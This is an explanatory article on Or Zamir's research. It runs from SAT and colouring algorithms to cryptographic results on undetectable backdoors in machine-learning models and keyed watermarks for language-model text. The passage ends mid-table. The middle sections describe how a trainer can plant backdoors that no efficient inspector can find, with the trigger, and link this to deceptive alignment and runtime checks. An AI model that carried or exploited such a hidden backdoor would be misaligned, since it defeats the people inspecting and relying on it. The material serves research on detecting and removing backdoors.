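# Or Zamir: from algorithms for hard problems to cryptography for machine learning

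## Training and early work on algorithms, 2012 to 2023

Or Zamir is a theoretical computer scientist at Tel Aviv University. He began with faster algorithms for hard combinatorial problems and is now best known for applying cryptography to machine learning. In 2022, he and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant in certain models a hidden way to change their answers, which no efficient inspector can discover without the key. This theorem is the main reason his work matters to people who want to verify AI models. In *Or Zamir*, a short Foresight Institute profile, he describes his recent research as "developing rigorous foundations for AI security and safety". Such theorems rest on the belief that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time, and Zamir spent his doctorate trying to solve problems of that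 kind faster.

### Career

Zamir's home page, *Or Zamir*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from Tel Aviv University (2012 to 2015), an overlapping master's degree finished in 2016, and a doctorate in 2020 under Haim Kaplan and Uri Zwick. His thesis is titled *Breaking Barriers for the Satisfiability and Coloring Problems*, according to the dblp bibliography's page *Or Zamir*. He then spent a year with the Simons Foundation's collaboration on algorithms and geometry. In 2021 he became a member of the School of Mathematics at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. A year later he became a research scholar in computer science at Princeton University, while also holding a visiting position at Columbia University.

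He returned to Tel Aviv in 2023 as a senior lecturer (equivalent to an assistant professor). His university faculty profile, *Dr. Or Zamir*, lists the appointment as 2020, but by his own account he held the American posts in between. His main awards from these years are the Rothschild Fellowship (2020) and the Blavatnik Prize (2021).

### Satisfiability

For both problems in the thesis, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method for finding one takes time that, in the worst case, grows very rapidly with the size of the input.

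In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the input is a list of clauses over variables that are each true or false, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. In k-SAT no clause has more than k entries, each of them a variable or its negation. Here is a small case of 3-SAT with variables a, b and c:

(a or b or c), (not a or b), (not b or c), (not c or a)

The last three clauses make the variables equal, because if a is true then b must be true, if b is true then c must be true, and if c is true then a must be true. The first clause rules out making them all false, so the only assignment that works makes all three true. Trying all eight assignments would also have found it, but n variables have $2^n$ assignments. A known method solves 2-SAT in time proportional to the length of the formula. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield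 one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Progress on such problems usually means lowering the base of the exponential. For 100 variables, $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$ and $1.307^n$ is about $4 \times 10^{11}$. At a billion steps a second, $2^n$ steps take about 40 trillion years and $1.307^n$ steps take about seven minutes. A computer a thousand times faster lets a $2^n$ algorithm handle only ten more variables in the same time. Theorists call a reduction in the base an exponential improvement and ignore slower-growing factors when comparing bases.

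When Zamir started, the best algorithm for k-SAT was PPSZ, named after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. It uses the same basic idea as a simpler predecessor, PPZ, which goes through the variables in random order. Given the values already chosen, if some clause can be true only when the next variable has a particular value, PPZ uses that value. Otherwise, it chooses the value at random. If a run fails, PPZ starts again.

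Suppose the formula has a single satisfying assignment. Then every variable has a critical clause, one that the variable alone makes true, because otherwise flipping that variable would give a second solution. In the example, the critical clause of b is (not a or b). If the other variables in the critical clause come earlier in the order, the algorithm infers the variable's value instead of tossing a coin. This happens with probability at least 1/k, so an average run makes at most $(1-1/k)n$ guesses, each right half the time. For 3-SAT, about $1.588^n$ runs are enough.

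PPSZ improves the inference by looking at small groups of clauses together. Suppose the order is a, c, b and the coin has correctly set a to true. No single clause now determines c, so PPZ has to guess. The clauses (not a or b) and (not b or c) together determine c, so PPSZ saves a guess, which doubles the chance that the run succeeds. On 3-SAT formulas with one solution (Unique 3-SAT), this lowers the base to 1.30703.

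*Faster k-SAT Algorithms using Biased-PPSZ* (Hansen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019), which Zamir wrote with his two supervisors and Thomas Dueholm Hansen, replaces the fair coin in PPSZ with a biased one. Even where logic does not settle a variable's value, the evidence may favour one value over the other. The algorithm sorts the variables it has to guess into types. If 60% of the variables of some type should be true, it guesses "true" for that type with probability 0.6. For 100 such variables, a fair coin gets every value right with probability $2^{-100}$, while the biased coin does so with probability of about $2^{-97}$, which is roughly seven times higher. The right bias is not known in advance, but there are few enough types that the algorithm can try a grid of values. The grid includes the fair coin, so the algorithm never does worse than PPSZ.

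It is not obvious that useful biases exist. The clearest example is a variant of 3-SAT in which every clause must contain both a true and a false entry. Two of the three entries then agree and the third differs, so if they are read in random order, the second differs from the first with probability 2/3. For ordinary k-SAT, the argument starts from a maximal collection of clauses that share no variables. In 3-SAT, if that collection is small, the algorithm can try all values for its variables, which leaves an easy 2-SAT problem. If it is large, many variables appear in its clauses, and their values are biased enough for the algorithm to exploit.

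The improvement was very small. For Unique 3-SAT the base fell from 1.30703 to 1.30699, which Hansen and colleagues round, "tongue in cheek", to a step from 1.308 to 1.307. This saves about 0.3% of the running time at 100 variables. Halving the running time takes more than 20,000 variables, far too many for either algorithm to finish. But earlier attempts had reduced the exponent by only about $10^{-24}$ and then $10^{-19}$, and nobody had improved on PPSZ for k above 3. Biased-PPSZ beat it for every k, so the old bound was not a natural limit.

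Dominik Scheder later showed that plain PPSZ, which uses a fair coin, runs faster than its inventors had proved and faster than the 2019 guarantee for the biased version. In July 2026, Jiang and Cai refined his argument in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* and obtained a base of about 1.306970 for Unique 3-SAT, again without changing the algorithm.

Three months later, AI systems made the effort to lower these bases obsolete, at least in theory. Since 1999 most of the field had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time. A subexponential running time, written $2^{o(n)}$, eventually drops below $c^n$ for every c above 1. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation found by its model. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer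 check each step. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. By late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had also produced an elementary 18-page proof, which the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Subexponential algorithms therefore beat every 3-SAT record of the form $c^n$, including Zamir's, on large enough inputs, but the older bounds are still smaller for any formula that someone could write down. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. For Anthropic's algorithm, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Even with the hidden constant set to one and logarithms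 to base 2, this drops below $1.307^n$ only at around $2^{560}$ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Colouring graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A k-colouring gives each vertex one of k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In exam timetabling, for example, the vertices are exams, the colours are time slots, and an edge joins two exams that share a student. The smallest number of colours that works for a graph is its chromatic number, which is three for a triangle and four for four vertices that are all joined to one another.

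Trying all colourings takes $k^n$ steps. In 1976 Eugene Lawler found a method whose base does not depend on k, and in 2009 Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto brought that base down to 2. Their algorithm uses the fact that each colour class is an independent set, a set of vertices with no edge inside it. It counts the independent sets within every subset $V'$ of the vertices, calls that number $i(V')$, and computes

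$$F(G) = \sum_{V' \subseteq V} (-1)^{|V|-|V'|}\, i(V')^k .$$

This sum equals the number of ways to cover the graph with an ordered list of k independent sets, so a k-colouring exists exactly when it is positive. In a graph of two vertices joined by an edge, the pair contains 3 independent sets, each single vertex contains 2 and the empty set contains 1, since the empty set counts as independent. With one colour the sum is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0, so one colour is too few. With two colours it is 9 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 2, which counts the two ways to give the vertices different colours.

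The sum has $2^n$ terms. Specialised algorithms were faster for three and four colours, but no known algorithm improved on $2^n$ for five or more. For k-SAT, by contrast, algorithms with a base below 2 had been known for every fixed k since 1985. *Breaking the $2^n$ barrier for 5-coloring and 6-coloring* (Zamir, 2020) gave algorithms with a base below 2 for five and six colours. It won the best student paper award at ICALP, a European theory conference, in 2021.

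Its key step concerns vertices with few neighbours. Let S be a set of such vertices, no two of them adjacent, and suppose every vertex outside S has already been coloured. The colouring extends to a vertex in S unless its neighbours already use all k colours. Each vertex in S can be considered separately because none are adjacent, and each condition involves only a few vertices. Zamir found a way to evaluate the large sum implicitly under these conditions, so that each vertex of S multiplies the running time by slightly less than 2. The argument is simplest when the members of S have no neighbours in common. To get close to that case in general, he proved a removal lemma. By this lemma, one can keep a sizeable share of any collection of small sets and make the kept sets disjoint by deleting comparatively few elements.

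The resulting theorem covers any graph in which a fixed fraction of the vertices, say 1%, have degree below some fixed bound. For such graphs, Zamir computes the chromatic number in $(2-\varepsilon)^n$ time, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive constant that depends on the fraction and the bound. Earlier results required a bound on the maximum or average degree, whereas this theorem allows any number of edges among the remaining vertices.

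The remaining graphs are those in which almost every vertex has many neighbours, so a small set of vertices touches nearly all the others. An algorithm can try every colouring of the small set without adding much running time, and each vertex next to the set loses at least one of its options. This reduces five-colouring to a problem with four options per vertex, for which algorithms faster than $2^n$ already existed. A more elaborate, randomised reduction removes two options and so handles six colours, with an exponentially small chance of missing a valid colouring. Seven colours would have needed an algorithm faster than $2^n$ for five options per vertex, and none was known. The constant $\varepsilon$ is also very small, and Zamir gives a limit on the removal lemma which implies that his technique cannot produce a large one.

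The question for seven or more colours stayed open until July 2026, when Zamir and Kevin Pratt of Columbia University independently found algorithms with a base below 2 for every fixed number of colours. Pratt (2026), in *Breaking the $2^n$ barrier for graph $k$-coloring*, uses Zamir's 2020 low-degree theorem as one component. Yamano and Shibuya (2026) point out in *Faster Exact Algorithms for 3- and 4-Coloring* that a subexponential algorithm for satisfiability also gives one for k-colouring, for every fixed k. The October AI results on satisfiability therefore improve on the colouring record too, with the same reservation about astronomically large inputs. Yamano and Shibuya also lowered the explicit bases for three and four colours.

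| Colours | Best bound before Zamir's 2020 paper | Zamir, 2020 | Best explicit exponential bound, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3289^n$ | no change | $1.3159^n$ (Yamano and Shibuya) |
| 4 | $1.7272^n$ | no change | $1.6933^n$ (Yamano and Shibuya) |
| 5 | $2^n$ | $(2-\varepsilon)^n$, deterministic | $(2-\varepsilon)^n$ |
| 6 | $2^n$ | $(2-\varepsilon)^n$, randomised | $(2-\varepsilon)^n$ |
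| 7 or more, fixed | $2^n$ | no change | $(2-\varepsilon_k)^n$, randomised (Zamir; Pratt) |

### Hardness as a resource

Zamir's other papers from these years cover data structures, distances in graphs and pure combinatorics, some of it with Noga Alon. Some of them prove limits on what programs can do. In 2021, with Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, he published tight bounds on the memory needed to solve the coin problem, in which a program reads the tosses of a biased coin one at a time and must determine which side the coin favors. A lower bound here proves that no program with less memory can succeed, whatever method it uses.

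Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about the time that 3-SAT requires. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that even after the October refutations, nobody has found or ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Researchers therefore argue from computational assumptions, which are unproved but widely tested beliefs that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a similar belief about exactly how much time one problem needs. In 2020 Zamir described it as strongly believed and inferred from it that exact colouring algorithms had to be exponential. It was refuted six years later. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose relying instead on a weaker belief from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which they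 show is equivalent to ruling out running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for 3-SAT. The new algorithms are too slow to refute this weaker hypothesis.

A reduction links an assumption to its consequences by proving that solving one problem efficiently would also solve another. Zamir used a reduction to go from five colours to lists of four, so that a fast algorithm for the lists gives a fast algorithm for the colouring. Cryptographers use reductions in reverse, relying on a problem's difficulty to protect their scheme. They show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard, and conclude that nobody will break it.

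Cryptography needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. NP-completeness doesn't guarantee this because it concerns only the worst inputs, so a system based on an NP-complete problem could still be insecure for many keys. The textbook candidate for a one-way function is multiplication. A laptop can quickly multiply two large random primes, and the difficulty of recovering them from the product has long protected RSA encryption (a large quantum computer would end that protection, so newer schemes use other problems). The existence of one-way functions is an assumption, and a stronger one than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

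Cryptographers use one-way functions to build objects that are computationally indistinguishable from other objects, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage. The advantage is the difference between the test's probability of answering "yes" on the first object and on the second. It is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of the secret key. A string is pseudorandom if it is generated from a short secret key but is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random string.

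Suppose a key of 256 bits generates a million bits of output. There are at most $2^{256}$ such outputs among the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of that length, so they are statistically far from random. An observer with unlimited time could try every key and check whether any reproduces the string. This is again an exhaustive search, over about $10^{77}$ keys, and the assumption is that no shortcut makes it feasible. Someone who has the key can check the string by running the generator once and comparing the output.

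## Undetectable backdoors and the limits of inspecting a model, 2021 to 2022

In 2022, Zamir and three co-authors proved that a model can have a backdoor (a hidden way to change its answers) and yet anyone who lacks the key cannot tell it from a model without one, just as they cannot tell a pseudorandom string from a random one.

Zamir met all three co-authors while he was in Princeton, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022). Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at Berkeley, had helped give cryptography its mathematical foundations in the 1980s and wanted the same rigour for attacks on machine learning. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT was an expert on the kind of hard problem on which the stronger of their two theorems relies. Michael Kim, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, hoped to reconnect cryptography and machine learning,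 which had grown apart, as he explained in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Zamir, who came from algorithms, told the Institute that his research was mainly about "proving what computers can't do and what are the reasons for that".

### Can a client check the model?

Many organisations pay someone else to train their models because they lack the expertise or the computing power. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, notes on a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) give the example of a bank that hires a startup to train a model for loan decisions. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the startup secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can take any customer's record and find a slightly different version that gets the opposite decision. Zamir and his co-authors imagine a trainer who sells this service to loan applicants. The bank would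 like to know whether such a key exists before it uses the model.

The bank's reason for outsourcing the work determines how closely it can inspect the model. A bank with no machine-learning staff can only feed the model inputs and look at the outputs, which researchers call black-box access. A bank that lacked only computing power can specify the type of network and the training procedure. It then has white-box access to the finished model, meaning it can read all the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

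Let $M$ be an honestly trained model, $\hat M$ a backdoored one and $D$ the training data. An inspector is any efficient algorithm $A$ that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every such inspector satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A^{M}(D)=1]-\Pr[A^{\hat M}(D)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where the superscript means that $A$ can query the model but not open it, $n$ is a security parameter that governs the length of the key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a negligible quantity. For white-box undetectability, the inspector receives the model itself:

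$$\left|\Pr[A(M,D)=1]-\Pr[A(\hat M,D)=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

This definition applies computational indistinguishability to models. An inspector who flags 5% of honest models also flags 5% of backdoored ones, to within a negligible difference. The definition covers every efficient inspector, including ones nobody has invented yet.

### The two theorems

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "deny", and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It also guarantees that people who open the model but lack the key cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. They may still notice the tampering, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

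The white-box theorem covers much simpler models. Its main case is the random Fourier feature network, which has a single layer of artificial neurons between input and output. Training adjusts only the final weights and leaves the others at their random starting values. The theorem relies on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the task is to find an approximately shortest step between two grid points. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

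Worst-case hardness is enough for this theorem, unlike with NP-complete problems, because earlier researchers had reduced the problem on arbitrary lattices to the randomly generated problem that the theorem uses. An efficient method for typical instances of the random problem would therefore give an efficient method for every lattice.

The authors also proved white-box undetectability for a second simple network, built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The proof assumes that it is computationally hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in only a few coordinates of noisy, high-dimensional data.

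| Models | What the inspector sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier feature networks, one hidden layer | The whole model and its training data | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks, one hidden layer | The whole model and its training data | Sparse PCA is hard |

The proof that white-box backdoors are undetectable is a reduction from a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve efficiently. It gives a fast way to turn an instance of that problem into a model that is clean or backdoored depending on the answer. A company with a fast program that recognised these backdoors noticeably better than chance could therefore use it to solve the problem. In the black-box case, an inspector can notice a difference only by finding an input where the clean and backdoored models disagree, and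 anyone who could do that could also break a cryptographic scheme that is secure if one-way functions exist.

Researchers had hidden backdoors in models before, and others had built detectors for them, but neither group could prove that its methods would keep working. Zamir told The Next Web (*Machine learning has an alarming threat*, 2022) that the new result was "not just a heuristic, but a mathematically sound concern". The result is still conditional, because an efficient algorithm for lattice problems would remove the support for the main white-box theorem. The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not change this, because the new 3-SAT algorithms take far longer than polynomial time.

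### Certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Such examples also exist in honestly trained models. Choi and Wu give a geometric argument for inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of them, then the fraction of inputs that lie within b bit changes of some error is at least

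$$1-\frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{\mu}.$$

For inputs of 10,000 bits and a 1% error rate, changing 300 bits is enough to reach an error from nearly 99% of inputs. The number of changes needed grows roughly with $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of bits. With a backdoor, it can grow as slowly as $n^{\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. If $\varepsilon = 1/4$, about ten changes are enough for any 10,000-bit input.

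This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. An efficient certifier cannot distinguish a robust model of a kind that the theorems cover from a backdoored counterpart in which every input has an adversarial example, so it must approve both with almost the same probability. If it never approves the backdoored model, it will almost never approve the robust one either. The Institute for Advanced Study quotes Zamir and his co-authors calling this "a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness".

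### What remained unproved

The theorems prove that such models can exist, but they provide no evidence that any deployed model has a backdoor. Kim made the same point in an article on BINUS University's page *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*, saying that nobody should conclude that every algorithm in use has a backdoor, "but they could". For models that the white-box theorem covers, a clean inspection report is almost no evidence that this kind of backdoor is absent.

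The 2022 work also did not show that every kind of model allows the stronger result. Modern networks have many layers, and training changes all their weights, so it is hard to prove anything about what survives training. Aleksander Mądry, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that the result did not surprise him but that he welcomed a rigorous justification of what the field had suspected. His colleague Ankur Moitra hoped it would be a step toward results for deeper models. Zamir told The Next Web that he and his co-authors strongly suspected similar constructions were possible for many other kinds of machine learning.

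They were at least partly right. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet certain conditions. They also point out that the earlier white-box work did not analyse how much advantage the secret key gives. A trainer gains little from the key if outsiders can find equally damaging inputs without it. They report that, for the lattice-based construction, an outsider can efficiently do even better than the key holder. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the theorem alone does not show that it gives its owner any special power.

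### Zamir's two remedies

In 2022 Zamir told The Next Web that using a network exactly as an outside trainer delivers it "can never be secure". The black-box theorem supports this claim for every classifier when the client only runs tests, but the evidence at the time covered only the two simple networks when the client reads the weights. Zamir did not conclude that people should stop using machine learning, and he suggested two ways for a client to avoid using the delivered network unchanged.

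One possible defense was to demand, along with the model, a proof that the trainer had done nothing suspicious. Cryptographers already have methods for proving that a computation followed a given procedure on given data. According to the 2022 paper, the proof must also certify that the random numbers used in training were genuinely random, because choosing them dishonestly can be enough to plant a backdoor.

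Researchers have since found other ways to use proofs from parties who may be lying. In refereed learning, a client wants to know which of two opaque models is better and can question two competing experts, only one of whom is honest. The client needs to look up only one correct answer itself to pick a model whose error is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better one. With a single expert of unknown honesty, it would have to look up nearly all the correct answers to do as well. However, the client could still pick a backdoored model, because the protocol compares only accuracy and such a model can be very accurate.

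Zamir's other remedy was to remove any backdoor from the model without first checking whether it had one. He compared this to using antibacterial gel against the coronavirus, since the gel removes any virus present and does no harm if there is none.

The 2022 paper already included a simple defence. The client averages the model's answers on random points near an input, instead of using its answer on the input itself, so small changes to the input have little effect on the result. The client has to choose in advance how large a change to protect against, and a larger one may still get through. A dishonest trainer who wants a wrong answer for a particular person can also corrupt the model's answers on all inputs close to that person's, which makes the average stable but wrong.

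### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the problem with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Zamir was not an author this time, but they credit him with the hand-washing analogy that explains their approach. They query the model at random points across the whole range of inputs and use the known structure of the task to work out the answer they want. The technique goes back to the 1980s, when computer scientists used it to get correct answers from programs with occasional bugs.

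The linear case shows how it works. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function g, so that g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r), and suppose the model f agrees with g on 99% of inputs. The trainer has chosen the other 1%, and the client's x may be among them. Instead of asking for f(x), the client picks a random r and computes

$$f(x+r)-f(r).$$

If both answers are correct, the result is g(x + r) − g(r) = g(x), whatever the model would have said about x itself.

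For example, suppose the inputs and outputs are whole numbers that wrap around to 0 after 99, and g(x) = 7x. The correct answer for 12 is 84, but the trainer has set f(12) to 0 and left every other value correct. If the client draws r = 30, the model gives f(42) = 94 and f(30) = 10, and the difference is 84. The method fails for only two of the 100 possible values of r. When r = 0, the client asks the model about 12 itself, and when r = 12, the client subtracts the corrupted answer as f(r).

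The same bound holds whichever 1% of inputs the trainer corrupts. Because r is uniformly random, x + r is too, so each has a 1% chance of being a corrupted input. The chance that at least one is corrupted is at most 2%. If the client repeats the calculation five times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of error drops below one in 12,000.

This trick works only for inputs that wrap around. If the inputs are real numbers from a bounded region, x + r can fall outside the region and has a distribution that depends on x, which the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through x, each of which, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. The values of a linear function at two points on a line determine it along the whole line, so the client can extrapolate to x, then repeat the process and take the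 median. The number of queries does not depend on n, the number of input coordinates, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

But the basic method loses accuracy. To get an answer within δ of the truth, the client needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as the answer the client wants. When the noise in the true data is benign, a refined method makes errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of n. For polynomials of degree d, the client needs d + 1 points on the line, and the error can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$, which quickly becomes impractical as the degree rises.

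The client can clean the whole model at once if the true function takes yes/no inputs and is a sum of parity patterns, each with substantial weight. A parity pattern depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". Such functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The suspect model is close to the true function on average, so it contains all of these patterns. The client extracts the list of patterns from the model and estimates their weights again from clean data. The list is the same with or without a backdoor, so the trainer's choices have almost no influence on the result.

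Cleaning can take much less computation than retraining. For functions that depend on only log n of their n inputs, the cleaning algorithm runs in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone.

The client does not have to trust the model, but the model must be accurate on average, which the client can check on a random sample, and the client must know that the true answers are close to one of these families of functions. The proofs also assume uniformly distributed inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some structure is necessary, because if the correct answers follow no pattern, cleaning a model takes about as many examples as training a new one. Nobody has shown that recognising faces or writing text has the required structure, so the method is not yet a defence for today's large models.

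### Waiting for the suspicious input

A client can also put off the decision until an input arrives. The 2022 theorems rule out telling whether a model has a backdoor, but telling whether a particular input exploits one may be easier. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

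The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it freely would win too easily. Given enough computing time, the defender can win almost always if ε is far below one over the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If it is 1,000, the attacker must be limited to altering much less than 0.1% of inputs. The defender uses the model's outputs on other inputs to predict the correct output for the current one, then compares the prediction with the model's actual output.

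An efficient defender can therefore protect any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the check takes no longer than running the tree once. But under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express any efficient computation, so this setting also has no general-purpose detector.

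Some researchers see this as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. The LessWrong post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the 2022 theorem as bleak news for anyone hoping to identify a deceptive model in advance, but notes that checking the model as it runs is still an option. The comparison has limits, since someone deliberately uses cryptography to hide a backdoor, and no one does this in ordinary training.

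Extra computation after the input arrives can also help against adversarial inputs that involve no planted backdoor. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task with many valid answers on which a defender who computes after seeing the input beats every defender who publishes a fixed model. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a defender who trains on a million examples and draws another thousand when the input arrives can withstand an attacker with a million examples, while no fixed model trained on a million examples withstands every attacker with a thousand. The task is artificial and the proof relies on several advanced cryptographic tools, so the result does not show how much the extra computation would help a real system.

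The defender's prospects also improve if the attacker has less control over training. Many practical attacks use data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts some of the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach a model the secret rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels on those examples. If the model can learn the rule from the labels, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together for a learnable rule and stayed at chance for a hard one.

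This does not contradict the 2022 theorems, in which the dishonest trainer controls more than the labels. The defender must also still obtain labelled triggers, which in practice come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating a past attack.

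## Watermarks that only a key holder can detect, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 Zamir, Miranda Christ of Columbia University and Sam Gunn of Berkeley designed an undetectable watermark, a signal in generated text that only the holder of a secret key can find. It was meant to let a company recognise text generated by its own model. The watermark uses the same kind of hiding as the backdoor theorem, which shows how a dishonest trainer can hide something from everyone who lacks the key.

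By 2023 students could have GPT-4 write their homework, and some teachers were using software that guesses from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, describe why this was not working. Users could often get past the software by asking the model to evade it. The software also accused people who had written their own work, more often when they were not native English speakers. It relies on differences between human and machine writing, which shrink as models improve. To make the point, the authors had a language model write the first paragraph of their paper and said so in the second.

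A company that runs a model can also watermark its text, because it controls how the model picks its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and drawing one at random. In the simplest watermark, the company secretly divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and makes the model choose green tokens more often. A text with far more green than red tokens probably came from the model. In slides on their paper, Christ and colleagues point out that if "banana" is on the red list, the model will avoid talking about bananas. Someone who writes a lot about bagels, which are on the green list, might be falsely accused. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a more careful scheme of this type earlier in 2023. It limits how far the probabilities move, but users can still measure the change.

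### Three requirements

Christ, Gunn and Zamir wanted a watermark that causes no measurable change at all. Their definition gives a suspicious user access to two systems. The first is the original model, and the second is either the original again or the watermarked version. The user can send any prompts to either system and can choose each prompt after reading the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient algorithm $D$ that the user might run satisfies

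$$\left|\Pr[D^{\mathrm{Model},\mathrm{Model}}=1]-\Pr[D^{\mathrm{Model},\mathrm{Wat}}=1]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $\mathrm{Wat}$ is the watermarked model and $\lambda$ is the security parameter, which here is also the length of the key in bits.

An undetectable watermark cannot make the text worse in any way that an efficient program can measure. Suppose it made the model slightly worse at arithmetic. A user could give thousands of sums to the model with and without the watermark, and the lower score would reveal which version was watermarked, so the watermark would not be undetectable. The same argument covers kinds of quality that the company never thought of testing. If the company later publishes the key, anyone can find the watermark, but the text is still just as good for every purpose that does not involve the key.

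The second requirement is soundness. Whatever text someone writes without knowledge of the key, the detector has only a negligible chance of flagging it.

The third is completeness, which means the detector almost never misses a response that took enough randomness to generate. The authors measure this randomness by the response's empirical entropy, $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives that exact response. A response with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Average entropy would be the wrong measure because it can be high even when most responses leave no room for a watermark, as with a model that nearly always answers "done" but occasionally writes an enormously long random string.

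### Marking and scoring the bits

The scheme first writes each token as a string of bits. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens in 2023, so 17 bits per token were enough. The model's probabilities for tokens determine the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.

An ordinary model would choose the bit with a fresh random number. The watermarked model instead computes a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 from the secret key. It outputs 1 if u ≤ p, where p is the probability the ordinary model gives to a 1, and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.7, then u is at most 0.7 in 70% of cases, so a 1 is as likely as it would be without the watermark.

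The detector has the key, so it can compute u for every bit. It does not know p, which depends on a prompt that it has not seen, but it does not need to. It gives each bit x the score

$$s(x,u)=\begin{cases}\ln(1/u) & \text{if } x=1,\\ \ln\bigl(1/(1-u)\bigr) & \text{if } x=0,\end{cases}$$

and adds up the scores. Suppose p = 0.7 and u = 0.1. The watermarked model outputs 1, which scores ln 10, or about 2.3. A person writing without the key might have produced a 0 at that position, which scores only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1.

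In unmarked text u has nothing to do with the bit, and the average score is 1. In marked text a 1 appears only when u is at most p. Its average score is therefore 1 + ln(1/p), and that of a 0 is 1 + ln(1/(1−p)). Weighting these by how often each bit appears gives

$$1+p\ln\frac1p+(1-p)\ln\frac1{1-p}.$$

Everything after the 1 is the entropy of the bit, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Over 400 bits, the expected totals are:

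| Text | Expected total | Excess over unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 400 | 0 |
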